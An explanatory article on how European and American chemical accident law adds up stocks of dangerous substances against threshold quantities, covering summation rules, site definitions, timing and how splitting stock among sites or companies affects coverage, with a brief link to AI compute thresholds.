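# How chemical safety law adds up quantities, how operators split stock to stay below thresholds, and what this implies for AI compute thresholds

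## What is a threshold quantity, and what has to be counted against it?

A threshold quantity is the amount of a dangerous substance at which a legal duty begins. Under chemical accident law in Europe and the United States, regulators publish tables that list a weight for each dangerous substance, and an operator whose stock reaches or passes that weight takes on duties to prevent and prepare for accidents. A swimming pool with a few cylinders of chlorine is below the thresholds, while a factory with thirty tonnes of it is well above them. A large release needs a large stock, so regulators use thresholds to place costly duties on the sites where one accident could hurt many people.

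### The three regimes

The European regime is named after Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud containing dioxin in 1976. The current law is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as the Seveso III Directive. In its recitals, the European Union cites Bhopal, Toulouse and Buncefield alongside Seveso as evidence of the harm major accidents can do. The directive protects human health and the environment, both on and off the site. It sets two tiers of duties, lower and upper, each with its own threshold quantity ("qualifying quantity" in the directive). At the lower tier, an operator must notify a public authority of what it holds and how much, and must write and carry out a major-accident prevention policy. At the upper tier, the operator must also produce a safety report that identifies possible accident scenarios and demonstrates that it has taken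 the necessary measures against them. Member states turn these duties into national law and appoint the authorities that supervise operators.

Both American regimes come from the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, in which Congress directed two agencies to write rules against chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The standard protects employees, and its 2002 edition, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, defines a catastrophic release as one that presents serious danger to people in the workplace. An employer who reaches the threshold must carry out a process hazard analysis, in which a team works through what could go wrong and which controls would stop it, and must repeat it at least every five years. The employer also has duties on operating procedures,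 training, equipment inspection and the control of changes.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote its Risk Management Program to protect people and the environment around the plant. The program's regulation, *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), began as a list of substances and thresholds, and EPA added the main duties in 1996. An operator with more than a threshold quantity in a process must analyze the worst release that could happen, coordinate with local emergency services and submit a risk management plan to EPA. Its other duties depend on which of three program levels applies to the process. The lightest level is open only to a process that has had no accident in the past five years that caused death, injury or environmental cleanup offsite, and that has no home, school or other public place within reach of a worst-case release. The heaviest level repeats OSHA's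 prevention duties almost in full.

These duties have changed several times and may change again. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February, would cut back several requirements added in 2024, including third-party audits and studies of safer technology. Its summary of the changes does not mention the threshold quantities or the definition of a process, the two provisions on which the counting depends. A plant below every threshold must still operate safely under the Clean Air Act's general duty clause, which applies whatever the quantity held and which EPA's regulation does not change.

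Threshold quantities vary a good deal between regimes, as a few substances from the American and European lists show.

| Substance | EPA threshold | European Union, lower tier | European Union, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Chlorine | 2,500 lb (1.1 tonnes) | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Bromine | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) | 20 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
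| Phosgene | 500 lb (0.2 tonnes) | 0.3 tonnes | 0.75 tonnes |
| Methyl isocyanate | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) | none | 0.15 tonnes |

The lower European threshold for ammonia is eleven times the American one, but for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, the American threshold is thirty times the European. Some of the ammonia gap may arise because the European Union compares its threshold with the stock of a whole site, while EPA compares its threshold with the stock in one process. Counting more stock would justify a higher threshold, but that makes Europe's much smaller figure for methyl isocyanate harder to explain. It is safer to treat each table as the product of its own regulator's choices than to read one as a stricter version of the other.

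The rules also differ on whether a stock exactly equal to the threshold triggers duties. European duties begin when a stock equals the listed quantity, and OSHA's begin "at or above" it, but EPA's begin only when the stock exceeds it. A process that holds exactly 10,000 pounds of butadiene, a flammable gas, therefore meets OSHA's threshold for flammable gases but does not exceed EPA's.

### What the number leaves open

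Suppose a plant keeps anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that food companies use as a refrigerant, in two tanks that hold 8,000 pounds each. EPA's threshold quantity for it is 10,000 pounds. Each tank is below the threshold, but together they hold 16,000 pounds, which is above it. Whether the plant exceeds the threshold depends on the aggregation rule, which sets which amounts an operator must add together before comparing the total with the threshold.

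An aggregation rule has to specify which substances to add together, over what area or equipment, under whose control, and at what moment. Small changes to the two-tank example illustrate each of these four points.

If the second tank instead holds hydrogen sulfide, another toxic gas with an EPA threshold of 10,000 pounds, the plant has as much toxic gas as before, and one fire could still burst both tanks. But a rule that adds only identical substances now gives two totals of 8,000 pounds, while adding toxic gases together gives 16,000. The three regimes differ on this point. The Seveso Directive adds different substances together most freely, and can cover a site where no single substance reaches its own threshold.

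To decide which quantities count as the same substance, an operator also has to know the substance's form and sometimes its use. EPA has one entry for anhydrous ammonia and another, with a threshold of 20,000 pounds, for ammonia in solution at a concentration of 20 percent or more. Ammonia that a farmer holds as fertilizer does not count at all.

When both tanks hold ammonia, whether their amounts are added together can depend on where the tanks are and whether pipes connect them. The European Union applies its threshold to the establishment, meaning the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present, so the distance between tanks on the same site matters little. OSHA and EPA apply theirs to the process, meaning an activity together with the group of vessels it uses, and a vessel can be anything from a reactor to a drum or a hose. Under their rules, the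 answer can be different for two tanks that stand side by side and share a pipe than for two at opposite ends of a large site.

Whether the law counts by tank, site or process makes a large difference even where nobody is trying to avoid it. Counting by tank favors plants with many small containers. Counting by site can bring in a large plant whose stock sits in scattered sheds, even if no two of them could burn together. Counting by process is meant to reflect how an accident would physically unfold, but it requires someone to judge which vessels one accident could reach.

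The second tank might belong to a different company, such as a tenant renting a corner of the yard or a subsidiary that the first company set up last year. If each legal entity's stock were counted separately, a company could halve its total on paper without moving any ammonia. American regulators have blocked the simplest versions of this. OSHA (2007) reads its standard as covering contiguous areas under the control of an employer "or group of affiliated employers". EPA's *General Applicability*, a chapter of guidance for operators, takes control to mean control by the corporation rather than day-to-day management of the site, so two divisions with separate managers can still form one source. Two unrelated companies on adjoining plots are a harder case, since neither may know exactly what the other holds.

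In the last variation, the plant fills its second tank only after it has emptied the first. It buys plenty of ammonia but never has more than 8,000 pounds on hand. The timing of the count determines whether the plant must declare 8,000 pounds, 16,000 pounds or a whole year's purchases.

A high enough threshold can also make it irrelevant whether the two tanks are counted together. Their 16,000 pounds is about 7.3 tonnes, roughly a seventh of the European lower-tier threshold for ammonia. In Europe the tanks alone would not bring the plant under the directive, though they could still count toward a total that includes other substances.

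### Stock at one moment

All three regimes measure the stock present at one time, not the amount a plant uses over a year. The European Union counts the maximum quantities that are "present or are likely to be present at any one time". OSHA (1994) confirmed, in reply to a law firm, that a process must contain the threshold quantity at one point in time, rather than in total over a period. EPA's *Should tank capacity be considered when determining thresholds?* bases the test on the maximum actual amount in the process.

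The threshold applies to the amount on site at one time, so a plant can use a large amount of a chemical each year without reaching it. A plant that received 9,000 pounds of ammonia every week, and used all of it before the next delivery, would go through 468,000 pounds a year and never reach a threshold of 10,000 pounds. A second plant that kept 12,000 pounds in one tank as a reserve would be over the threshold even if it used none of it all year.

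The threshold applies to the amount on site at one time, not annual use, because these laws address sudden releases, which can involve only what the plant holds when a tank fails. EPA's definition of a worst-case release similarly starts from the largest quantity that could escape from a single failed vessel or pipe. Annual use gives some indication of how often workers connect hoses and unload trucks, which is when accidents can happen, but the threshold does not take it into account.

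Under these regimes, operators must count the peak quantity. They cannot use the average over the year or the level on the day of an inspection. EPA tells operators to use the largest quantity they ever have in the vessel, which may be more than the normal operating maximum. If a tank serves as emergency storage, the operator must count what it might have to hold in an emergency. The tank's capacity does not determine the count, so a tank built for 20,000 pounds counts as 9,000 if the operator never puts more than that in it.

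EPA's *What if the quantity in the process fluctuates?* covers operators who are below the threshold today but will exceed it from time to time. They have no duties under the program until their stock exceeds the threshold, and then they must comply immediately. A brief peak therefore triggers the same duties as a permanent stock of the same size. Because a hazard assessment and a risk management plan take time to write, EPA suggests filing early. The European Union requires operators to inform the authority before any significant increase in the quantity present.

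EPA counts the amount of a substance that a process actually contains. The European rules also count the "anticipated presence" of a substance, and they include substances that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control. A plant that stores no toxic gas may therefore have to count the gas that its other chemicals would give off in a runaway reaction or a warehouse fire.

A delivery counts as a plant's stock once it is no longer in transport. According to EPA, a plant counts the contents of a railcar that it parks on its private siding and uses as a storage tank. A tank truck that is still hitched to its tractor while it unloads is in transport, so the plant counts only what has already passed into its hoses and tanks.

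Some AI laws impose duties once a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a fixed number. The people who write these laws must also decide what to add together when a developer spreads the work over several runs or models. Unlike the amount of ammonia in a tank, which can fall, training compute only accumulates.

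## How does the Seveso Directive add different substances together?

A site can hold a dozen dangerous substances, each below its own threshold, and still have enough material for a major accident. The Seveso Directive covers such sites through the summation rule in note 4 to Annex I, which lists the substances and their thresholds, called qualifying quantities. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its qualifying quantity and adds up the results. If the sum is 1 or more, the directive applies.

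The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counted 11,059 establishments under the directive in 2022, about 43 percent of them in the upper tier. It doesn't give the number covered through the summation rule alone. The report describes changes to the forms member states use to send in their data, but none to Annex I, and in July 2026 the European Union still defined both tiers by referring to note 4. The Commission still enforces the directive. According to CDE Almería's *La Comisión remite a Polonia al TJUE por incumplir la Directiva Seveso* (2026), it took Poland to the EU's Court of Justice in November 2026 over gaps in the Polish rules on safety reports and emergency plans, among other things. After leaving the European Union, Great Britain kept the same sum of ratios, which is set out in *The Control of Major Accident Hazards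 Regulations 2015* (2015).

### The formula

Under note 4, the directive applies to a site if

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

where q1 is the number of tonnes of the first substance on the site, Q1 is its qualifying quantity, and so on for every other substance. Each fraction is the share of its own threshold that a substance takes up. A site with half a threshold of one toxic substance and half a threshold of another has a sum of exactly 1, so the directive covers it. The qualifying quantities act as exchange rates. At the lower tier chlorine has a qualifying quantity of 10 tonnes and methanol has one of 500, so a tonne of chlorine adds as much to the sum as 50 tonnes of methanol.

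The operator needs one sum with the upper-tier quantities and another with the lower-tier quantities. *COMAH 2015*, a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (Mallafrè Garcia, Fraser and Wilday, 2015), advises calculating the upper-tier sum first, and the lower-tier sum only if the first is below 1. A site whose individual stocks reach only the lower tier can still reach the upper tier on the sum. Suppose it holds 12 tonnes of chlorine, which has a lower-tier quantity of 10 tonnes and an upper-tier quantity of 25, and 110 tonnes of other toxic substances with quantities of 50 and 200 tonnes. The upper-tier sum is 12/25 + 110/200, or 1.03, so the operator must write a safety report.

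The European Union requires operators to calculate three separate sums, one for each kind of hazard, and the directive applies if any sum reaches 1.

| Sum | Hazards that it adds together | An example category, with its lower-tier and upper-tier quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Acute toxicity, and serious organ damage from a single exposure | Acute Toxic 2: 50 and 200 tonnes |
| Physical | Explosives, flammable gases, aerosols and liquids, oxidizers, organic peroxides, and substances that react or ignite by themselves | Flammable gases: 10 and 50 tonnes |
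| Environmental | Toxicity to life in water | Aquatic Acute 1: 100 and 200 tonnes |

An operator may have to work out six sums, one for each of the three hazard groups at each of the two tiers. A substance with hazards in more than one group counts in the sums for each of those groups. If it has two hazards within the same group, the operator uses the lower of the two qualifying quantities. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues give the example of a flammable liquid that is also self-reactive. Its lower-tier quantity is 5,000 tonnes as a flammable liquid and 50 tonnes as a self-reactive substance, so the operator uses 50 tonnes in the sum for physical hazards. They also report that people in industry often find these calculations confusing, although the current directive left them essentially unchanged.

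The rule that operators count the maximum quantity present at any one time is clear for a single substance but less clear for several. Suppose a warehouse holds 6 tonnes of one toxic substance in spring and 6 tonnes of another in autumn, each with a qualifying quantity of 10 tonnes. Dividing each maximum by its qualifying quantity and adding the results gives 1.2, but the sum for the substances present at any one time never exceeds 0.6. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues describe the calculation as adding the maximum amount of each substance, which would bring the warehouse under the directive. The words "at any one time" could also support the lower figure, and note 4 does not settle the point.

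Many questions of this kind have gone to the Seveso Expert Group, a Commission expert group that discusses the directive with Commission staff. *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) collects the group's conclusions. The answers are not legally binding or an official position of the Commission, and only the European Court of Justice can give a final ruling on what the directive means. They are still a good guide to how national authorities are likely to count quantities.

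Like EPA, the Seveso Expert Group counts brief peaks. It found no exemption in the directive for sites that exceed the quantities for less than six months. It added that a site whose stock temporarily drops below the quantities may prefer to keep complying, since it would otherwise have to resubmit its notification and safety report.

### Named substances and grouped entries

Annex I has two parts. Part 1 lists hazard categories, such as flammable gases, with a pair of qualifying quantities for each. Part 2 lists 48 substances or groups of substances with their own quantities. If a substance is covered by both parts, the operator normally uses the quantities in Part 2.

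Chlorine is one of the named substances. It also belongs to Acute Toxic 2, a category for substances that are poisonous in small doses but less so than those in category 1. The category's lower-tier quantity is 50 tonnes, while chlorine's own is 10. The Seveso Expert Group considered a site with x tonnes of chlorine and y tonnes of unnamed Acute Toxic 2 substances, and had to choose between two lower-tier formulas:

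- x/10 + y/50, in which chlorine keeps its own quantity
- (x + y)/50, in which chlorine takes on the quantity of its category

The Directive uses the sum x/10 + y/50, where x is the tonnes of chlorine and y is the tonnes of less dangerous substances stored with it. If chlorine were also divided by 50, an operator could make it count for a fifth as much by storing it with those substances. A named substance's hazard category determines which sum it enters, and its threshold in Part 2 determines how much it counts.

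Two named substances combine in the same way. Ethylene oxide and propylene oxide each have a lower-tier quantity of 5 tonnes, and a company that holds 4 tonnes of each is below both. The Seveso Expert Group confirmed that the summation rule applies to them, so the company's total is 4/5 + 4/5, or 1.6.

Being named in Part 2 can make a substance count for less. Petroleum products, which include petrol, diesel and jet fuel, have a lower-tier quantity of 2,500 tonnes. Many of them are toxic enough to aquatic life that they would otherwise fall under a general category with a quantity of 200 tonnes. A depot with 300 tonnes of such a fuel would score 1.5 in the environmental sum under the general category, but it scores only 0.12 under the named entry. The Seveso Expert Group attributes the higher quantity to the standard safety systems for these fuels and the legislators' wish to exclude small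 petrol stations. The exchange rates therefore reflect both how much harm a substance can do and how well industry already controls it.

Some entries in Part 2 cover several substances, and the operator adds the weights of these substances directly, whatever hazard group each belongs to. One entry lists 17 carcinogens, including hazardous substances such as hydrazine and dimethyl sulphate, with a lower-tier threshold of 0.5 tonnes and an upper-tier threshold of 2 tonnes for the whole list. The Seveso Expert Group says that a site holding more than 2 tonnes of these in total is an upper-tier establishment even if it holds less than 2 tonnes of each, because the entry is a single item. For example, three of the carcinogens at 0.8 tonnes each come to 2.4 tonnes, which exceeds the threshold without any need to calculate fractions. The entries on nickel compounds, liquefied flammable gases and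 petroleum products work the same way.

The dioxin entry weights compounds by their toxicity. Its only threshold is one kilogram, measured in equivalents of the compound TCDD. The operator multiplies the quantity of each related compound by a factor, from 1 for TCDD down to 0.0003 for the least toxic, and adds the results. A kilogram of the least toxic compound therefore counts as 0.3 grams.

Six entries, including dioxins and methyl isocyanate, have an upper-tier quantity but no lower-tier one. The Seveso Expert Group takes this to mean that such a substance creates no duties for a site until the site holds the upper-tier quantity, when the duties of both tiers begin together. This interpretation covers the substance on its own, but leaves open what an operator should do with 0.1 tonnes of methyl isocyanate in a lower-tier sum, because note 4 provides no number to divide by.

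### A worked example

A site holds 4 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of unnamed Acute Toxic 2 substances, both well below their lower-tier quantities of 10 and 50 tonnes. The operator later adds 6 tonnes of the unnamed substances.

| Stock | Lower-tier health sum | Upper-tier health sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tonnes of chlorine, 25 tonnes of unnamed toxic substances | 4/10 + 25/50 = 0.90 | 4/25 + 25/200 = 0.285 |
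| 4 tonnes of chlorine, 31 tonnes of unnamed toxic substances | 4/10 + 31/50 = 1.02 | 4/25 + 31/200 = 0.315 |

With 25 tonnes of the unnamed substances, the site is outside the directive. It becomes a lower-tier establishment at 30 tonnes, where the sum reaches 1. At 31 tonnes, the operator has lower-tier duties even though it holds only 40 percent of the lower-tier threshold for chlorine and 62 percent of the one for the unnamed substances. It would have to write a safety report if the upper-tier sum reached 1, which would take 168 tonnes of the unnamed substances with the chlorine unchanged.

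If the Seveso Expert Group had chosen the formula it rejected, the second stock would have scored (4 + 31)/50, or 0.70, and the site would have stayed outside the Directive.

Chlorine is also toxic to aquatic life, so the operator has to check the environmental sum separately. The 4 tonnes of chlorine are again divided by chlorine's own qualifying quantity of 10 tonnes, which gives 0.40, even though an unnamed substance with the same aquatic hazard would have a qualifying quantity of 100 tonnes. If none of the 31 tonnes of other substances harms aquatic life, the sum stays at 0.40. If all of them fall in Aquatic Acute 1, they add 31/100, and the sum is 0.71. Both results are below 1, so only the health sum brings this site under the directive.

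The physical sum depends on how the operator classifies chlorine. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues count it in the health and environmental sums but not in the physical one, reasoning that an operator should not count a substance toward a hazard it does not have. If chlorine were also classified as an oxidizing gas, a category in the physical group, it would add 0.40 to that sum as well. The result for this site would be the same, but the physical sum for a site that also held 7 tonnes of flammable gas would rise from 0.70 to 1.10. When a sum is near 1, a single line in a substance's classification can determine whether it reaches 1, and operators have to recheck such sums when the European Union updates its catalogue of classifications.

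### One liquid at different temperatures and pressures

The qualifying quantity for a flammable liquid depends on how the operator keeps it. Most flammable liquids have a lower-tier quantity of 5,000 tonnes at ordinary temperature and pressure. This falls to 50 tonnes where high pressure or temperature could create a major-accident hazard, and to 10 tonnes for a liquid held above its boiling point. A hot, pressurized liquid can escape as vapor, which spreads much faster than a pool of cold liquid.

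The Seveso Expert Group considered a site with 5,000 tonnes of o-xylene, an industrial solvent, stored at ambient temperature, 10 tonnes under elevated pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes in use above its boiling point. The group answered that the operator should treat the three portions as if they were different substances, each with the threshold that fits its conditions, and then combine them with the summation rule, rather than apply the strictest threshold to the whole stock.

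At the lower tier, this gives 5,000/5,000 + 10/50 + 5/10, or 1.7. The stored solvent alone would have put the site in the lower tier. The upper-tier sum is 5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50, or 0.25, so the site stays in the lower tier. If the operator had to count all 5,015 tonnes as boiling liquid, the stock would be about a hundred times the upper-tier quantity of 50 tonnes. Where conditions fluctuate, the group recommends assuming the worst conditions.

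The answer also shows that member states measure stock differently. The maximum amount may mean the quantity the operator expects to hold, the capacity of its tanks or the quantity its permit allows, depending on the kind of site and national practice. EPA counts actual contents, so a half-empty tank could count for twice as much in a member state that uses capacity as it would under EPA's approach.

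### The 2% rule

A large site may have small amounts of dangerous substances in laboratories, workshops and water-treatment sheds. Note 3 to Annex I spares the operator from adding up all of them. The operator leaves a quantity out of the total if it meets two conditions:

- it is no more than 2 percent of the relevant qualifying quantity
- its location is such that it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site

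At the lower tier, 2 percent comes to 200 kilograms of chlorine or one tonne of unnamed Acute Toxic 2 substances. At the upper tier, it comes to 500 kilograms and 4 tonnes. Since the note refers to the "relevant" quantity, 3 tonnes of such a substance would seem to count toward the lower-tier sum but not the upper-tier one.

The layout of a site affects the calculation only through the condition on location. A cylinder of flammable gas next to a chlorine tank counts, however small it is, because a fire there could rupture the tank, but the same cylinder in a shed on the far side of a field may not. The condition covers only accidents elsewhere on the site, so an operator can leave out a batch that might injure someone standing beside it.

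The Directive applies the rule to substances present "only in quantities equal to or less than 2 %" of the qualifying quantity. The Seveso Expert Group takes "only" to refer to the quantity under consideration. On this reading, an operator with 4 tonnes of chlorine in its main store may ignore another 100 kilograms in a distant shed, provided that the shed meets the condition on location. A stricter reader might take "only" to refer to the whole stock, in which case the operator would have to count the 100 kilograms.

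Another answer deals with substances that have two hazards. An operator might keep 1.5 tonnes of an unnamed substance in an isolated place, and the substance might be in both Acute Toxic 2 and Aquatic Acute 1. That amount is 3 percent of the lower-tier quantity for toxicity and 1.5 percent of the lower-tier quantity for aquatic harm. The Seveso Expert Group would have the operator count it in the health sum, at 0.03, and leave it out of the environmental sum.

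The 2% rule only helps decide whether the directive applies and which tier the site belongs to. Once a site has to produce a safety report, the Seveso Expert Group expects the report to cover all the hazardous substances on the site, including the lots the operator left out of the sums. The operator may be able to skip the detailed accident scenarios for small isolated lots, but should still mention the substances and explain why they present no major-accident hazard.

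### Which divisions change the sum

Dividing a substance among smaller tanks or separate buildings on the same site, or closing the valves between tanks, does not change the sum as long as every part is counted. The lower-tier threshold for chlorine is 10 tonnes, so 8 tonnes in one tank score 8/10, or 0.80. Two tanks of 4 tonnes score 4/10 + 4/10, which is also 0.80, and eight tanks of 1 tonne give the same result. This makes the rule hard to evade with equipment alone, but an operator who spreads its chlorine out for safety gets no credit for it in the sum.

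An operator also gains nothing by replacing one large stock with smaller stocks of several substances from the same hazard group. Hydrogen, acetylene, ethylene oxide and propylene oxide are all flammable, and each has a lower-tier quantity of 5 tonnes. An operator with 4.9 tonnes of each would be below all four thresholds, but its physical sum would be 3.92. If the rule added only identical substances, this operator would have no duties. Switching to substances with higher qualifying quantities or keeping a liquid cooler does lower the sum, but these changes usually make the stock less dangerous too.

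The directive adds substances together only within each hazard group. Suppose a site holds 45 tonnes of unnamed Acute Toxic 2 substances, 9 tonnes of flammable gas and 90 tonnes of a substance in Aquatic Acute 1, each with only one hazard. The health, physical and environmental sums are each 0.9. Because each sum is below 1, the site falls outside the directive, even though the three sums total 2.7.

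A fair reason to keep the sums separate is that many substances have more than one hazard, and a combined total would count them repeatedly. Five tonnes of chlorine would score 0.5 for health and 0.5 for the environment, so a site would reach the combined threshold with only half of chlorine's own threshold quantity. The European Union could have avoided this by counting each substance once, under its most serious hazard. Separate sums do not reflect how the hazards interact. For example, burning gas can rupture a tank of poison, and firefighting water can wash pollutants into a river. A site stays below the threshold only if each of its three sums is below 1, so the total across the three groups is always less than 3.

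Three further categories are not in any of note 4's three groups, so they are left out of the sums. They cover substances that react violently with water, or that give off flammable or toxic gas when they touch it. Each category has its own qualifying quantity. A site could hold 99 tonnes of a substance that gives off flammable gas in water and 49 tonnes of one that gives off toxic gas, each just under its lower-tier quantity. The operator would not have to add them together unless they also had a hazard from one of the three groups, even though one flood could reach both.

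Diluting a substance can increase the quantity that counts towards a threshold or take the substance out of a named entry. For most mixtures the operator counts the whole weight, not just the weight of the dangerous ingredient. The Seveso Expert Group allows net content only for explosive and pyrotechnic articles. The entry for carcinogens, which covers hydrazine, includes mixtures that contain more than 5 percent of them and has a lower-tier threshold of 0.5 tonnes. A site with 100 kilograms of pure hydrazine is at a fifth of that threshold. If the same hydrazine is held as a 10 percent solution, the solution weighs one tonne and the site is at twice the threshold. A 5 percent solution would weigh two tonnes but fall outside the entry. It may still count under a general hazard category, because Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues hold that a mixture outside the named entries takes the threshold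 quantities for its own hazards.

The 2% rule has another gap, at least on paper. Note 3 does not limit how many lots an operator may leave out, so an operator could apparently ignore any number of isolated lots that are each at or below 2%, whatever they add up to. This is an inference from the wording, as neither the directive nor the Seveso Expert Group states it.

The site in the worked example might leave the directive by moving very little stock. Its lower-tier health sum was 1.02, with 4 tonnes of chlorine and 31 tonnes of unnamed toxic substances. Suppose the operator moves 200 kilograms of chlorine to one isolated shed and a tonne of the other substances to another. Each lot is exactly 2 percent of its qualifying quantity, so the operator now counts only 3.8 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of the rest. The sum falls to 0.98 and the directive no longer applies, although all 35 tonnes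 are still on the site.

This would not work well on a large scale. An operator would need 50 lots of the maximum size to leave out a full threshold's worth, and each would have to be kept where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. Few sites have room for that, and an inspector could reasonably treat neighboring sheds as one location. The inference is also weaker for lots of a single substance, because it then depends on the Expert Group's reading of the word "only". If the Court of Justice took "only" to refer to the whole stock, the operator in the example would have to count all its chlorine again, and the chlorine alone would bring the sum back to 1.00. An operator with many different substances, each in one small isolated lot, would not need the group's reading, because the plain words of note 3 exclude them all.

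## What counts as one site under the Seveso Directive?

Dividing stock within one site generally leaves the Seveso sum unchanged, but an operator can lower the sum by moving chlorine to what counts as a different site, or by letting another company hold it. The effect of splitting stock therefore depends on where the site, which the Directive calls an "establishment", ends.

### The definition of an establishment

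Article 3(1) of the current Seveso Directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), defines an establishment as "the whole location under the control of an operator" where one or more installations contain dangerous substances. This includes "common or related infrastructures or activities".

"Whole location" means that the count extends beyond a single tank or plant. The directive sets no maximum size for a location, and its definition does not address sites divided by a public road or river. Britain's earlier regulations treated two areas under the same person's control as one if only a road, railway or inland waterway separated them. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* follow the directive's wording and omit this rule, so someone now has to judge whether the two sides of a road make up one location.

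The operator is the person or company that runs or controls the establishment or an installation in it. National law may also treat whoever holds the decisive economic or decision-making power over how the plant functions as the operator. Owning the land does not by itself make someone the operator, so if a landlord rents out a tank farm and takes no part in running it, the operator would normally be the tenant.

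An installation is a technical unit in which someone produces, uses, handles or stores dangerous substances. It includes the pipework, warehouses, private railway sidings, docks and jetties that the unit needs, whether floating or on land. One establishment can contain dozens of installations, and the operator compares their combined stock with the qualifying quantities. The establishment also includes infrastructure that the installations share, such as a boiler house or a bridge that carries pipes between plants.

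### The largest stock at any one time

Even a brief peak in stock can bring a site under the directive. The operator must notify the authority a reasonable time before any change to its activities that will take the stock over a qualifying quantity. If the stock will exceed the upper-tier quantity, the operator must also send in its safety report before the change. A company that expects to exceed that quantity for six weeks in spring therefore has to submit the report before the extra stock arrives.

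The operator of a site already under the directive must announce any significant increase in stock in advance. The Seveso Expert Group thinks that 10 percent may be a reasonable threshold for a significant increase in many cases, but that a smaller increase can be significant where the stock is already very large.

The directive excludes transport and the temporary storage directly related to it, including loading and unloading at docks and marshalling yards, but only outside establishments. The Seveso Expert Group considered a warehouse with 20 tonnes of Acute Toxic 1 substances, the most poisonous category. The operator claimed that 16 tonnes should not count because they were in transit. The group rejected the claim because the purpose of the warehouse was to store dangerous substances and 20 tonnes were there continuously.

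The category has qualifying quantities of 5 and 20 tonnes, so the full stock of 20 tonnes puts the warehouse in the upper tier. If the operator could have deducted the 16 tonnes, the remaining 4 would have left the warehouse outside the directive.

The group was more lenient with aircraft. An airport must count the kerosene in its storage tanks and distribution network, but not the fuel in the tanks of aircraft on the ground, because each aircraft stays only for a limited time. That reason is not entirely convincing, since new aircraft replace the ones that leave a busy airport, and the total fuel on the ground may be as steady as the stock in the warehouse. The group's other reason, that the directive does not cover aviation safety, explains the difference better.

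### Separate plots and the 500-meter rule

Suppose one company stores chlorine on two plots 400 meters apart, with other people's land in between. Under the current directive, whether the plots form one location is a matter of judgment. The first Seveso Directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 24 June 1982 on the major-accident hazards* (1982), set a distance. Its quantities applied to each installation, or group of installations, belonging to one "manufacturer", the equivalent of today's operator. Installations formed a group if they were close enough for one to make an accident at another worse, and in any case if they were less than about 500 meters apart.

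With 6 tonnes of chlorine on each plot, the company would have had to count 12 tonnes, which was above the 10 tonnes at which the general safety duties began for chlorine in a separate store. Moving the plots 600 meters apart might not have helped, because the company would still have had to add the stocks together if an accident on one plot could foreseeably aggravate the hazard on the other. A later amendment, reproduced by Lexploria, kept the same two tests for groups of stores.

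The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), known as Seveso II, replaced this rule. Its annex applies the quantities to each establishment and mentions no distance. It defined an establishment as the "whole area" under an operator's control, and the current directive has changed "area" to "location". The new rule could raise the total for a large chemical works, since tanks two kilometers apart on the same site now count together. For a company with scattered plots, whether they formed one establishment became a matter of judgment.

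German lawyers still gave weight to distance. *Safety responsibility in establishments subject to the major accidents legislation* (2002), a study for the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's federal environment agency, concluded that quantities should be added together only if an accident could spread between the installations. They might be close together, or a pipeline might connect them, in which case it matters how quickly an accident at one could affect the other. A shared computer system is not enough. This reading makes sense as a description of the hazard, but the words "whole area" and "whole location" contain no such condition.

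Great Britain still has a 500-meter rule, but in planning law. Under the *Planning (Hazardous Substances) Act 1990*, a company needs consent to keep a hazardous substance on its land once the total reaches a "controlled quantity". The total includes the company's stock on other land, or in structures, within 500 meters. Since 1999 it has also included stock at any distance on other land that the company controls and that forms a "single establishment" with the first plot. Stock that meets both tests counts only once. Both tests were still in force in July 2024. England uses these consents to carry out the Seveso Directive's land-use requirements, according to *Hazardous substances*, the British government's planning guidance.

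A British company with plots 400 meters apart may therefore need planning consent for its combined stock, even though the safety regulations treat each plot as a separate location below the threshold. Neither the British rule nor the 1982 one has ever added the stocks of independent companies. If a different company controlled the second plot, the chlorine there would not count toward the first company's total, even if the tanks were ten meters apart.

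### Two operators side by side

Two companies each hold 8 tonnes of chlorine, on opposite sides of a fence. A single operator holding all 16 tonnes would be above the lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes. With two operators, each has a sum of only 0.8 (8 divided by 10), so neither has duties under the directive, even though one fire could reach both stocks.

Companies often operate side by side for commercial reasons. *Chemical Hazards Risk Management in Industrial Parks and Domino Effect Establishments* (Larsen, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes sites that one operator used to run and several companies now share, sometimes with an outside firm in charge of maintenance or emergency response. Fourteen countries reported 353 groups of establishments where an accident at one could cause an accident at another, and 282 of them were in industrial parks. Some countries had not yet identified their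 groups, so the true number was higher. Most countries inspected each operator in a park separately.

Whether two companies count as one operator depends on control. American regulators add together the stock of affiliated employers, but the Umweltbundesamt found German law much more reluctant to do so. Under German law, installations with different operators stay separate unless one company controls the other so closely that the activity can justifiably be attributed to the controlling company. Neither a majority shareholding nor a lease is enough. A parent company could apparently move half of its chlorine to a subsidiary next door and keep most of the subsidiary's shares, and the two companies would still count as separate operators.

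According to the study, dividing a hazardous site among several companies can take it out of the Seveso rules and leave its installations under the general duties of German pollution law. The authorities cannot forbid the division, because their powers cover only physical dangers and a change of ownership on paper is not one. They can set conditions in permits, but these cannot recreate the full Seveso duties. European law would not stop Germany from passing a stricter rule, according to the study.

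These conclusions date from 2002, and national law may have changed. The directive itself probably still has this weakness, since its current definition depends on control by an operator.

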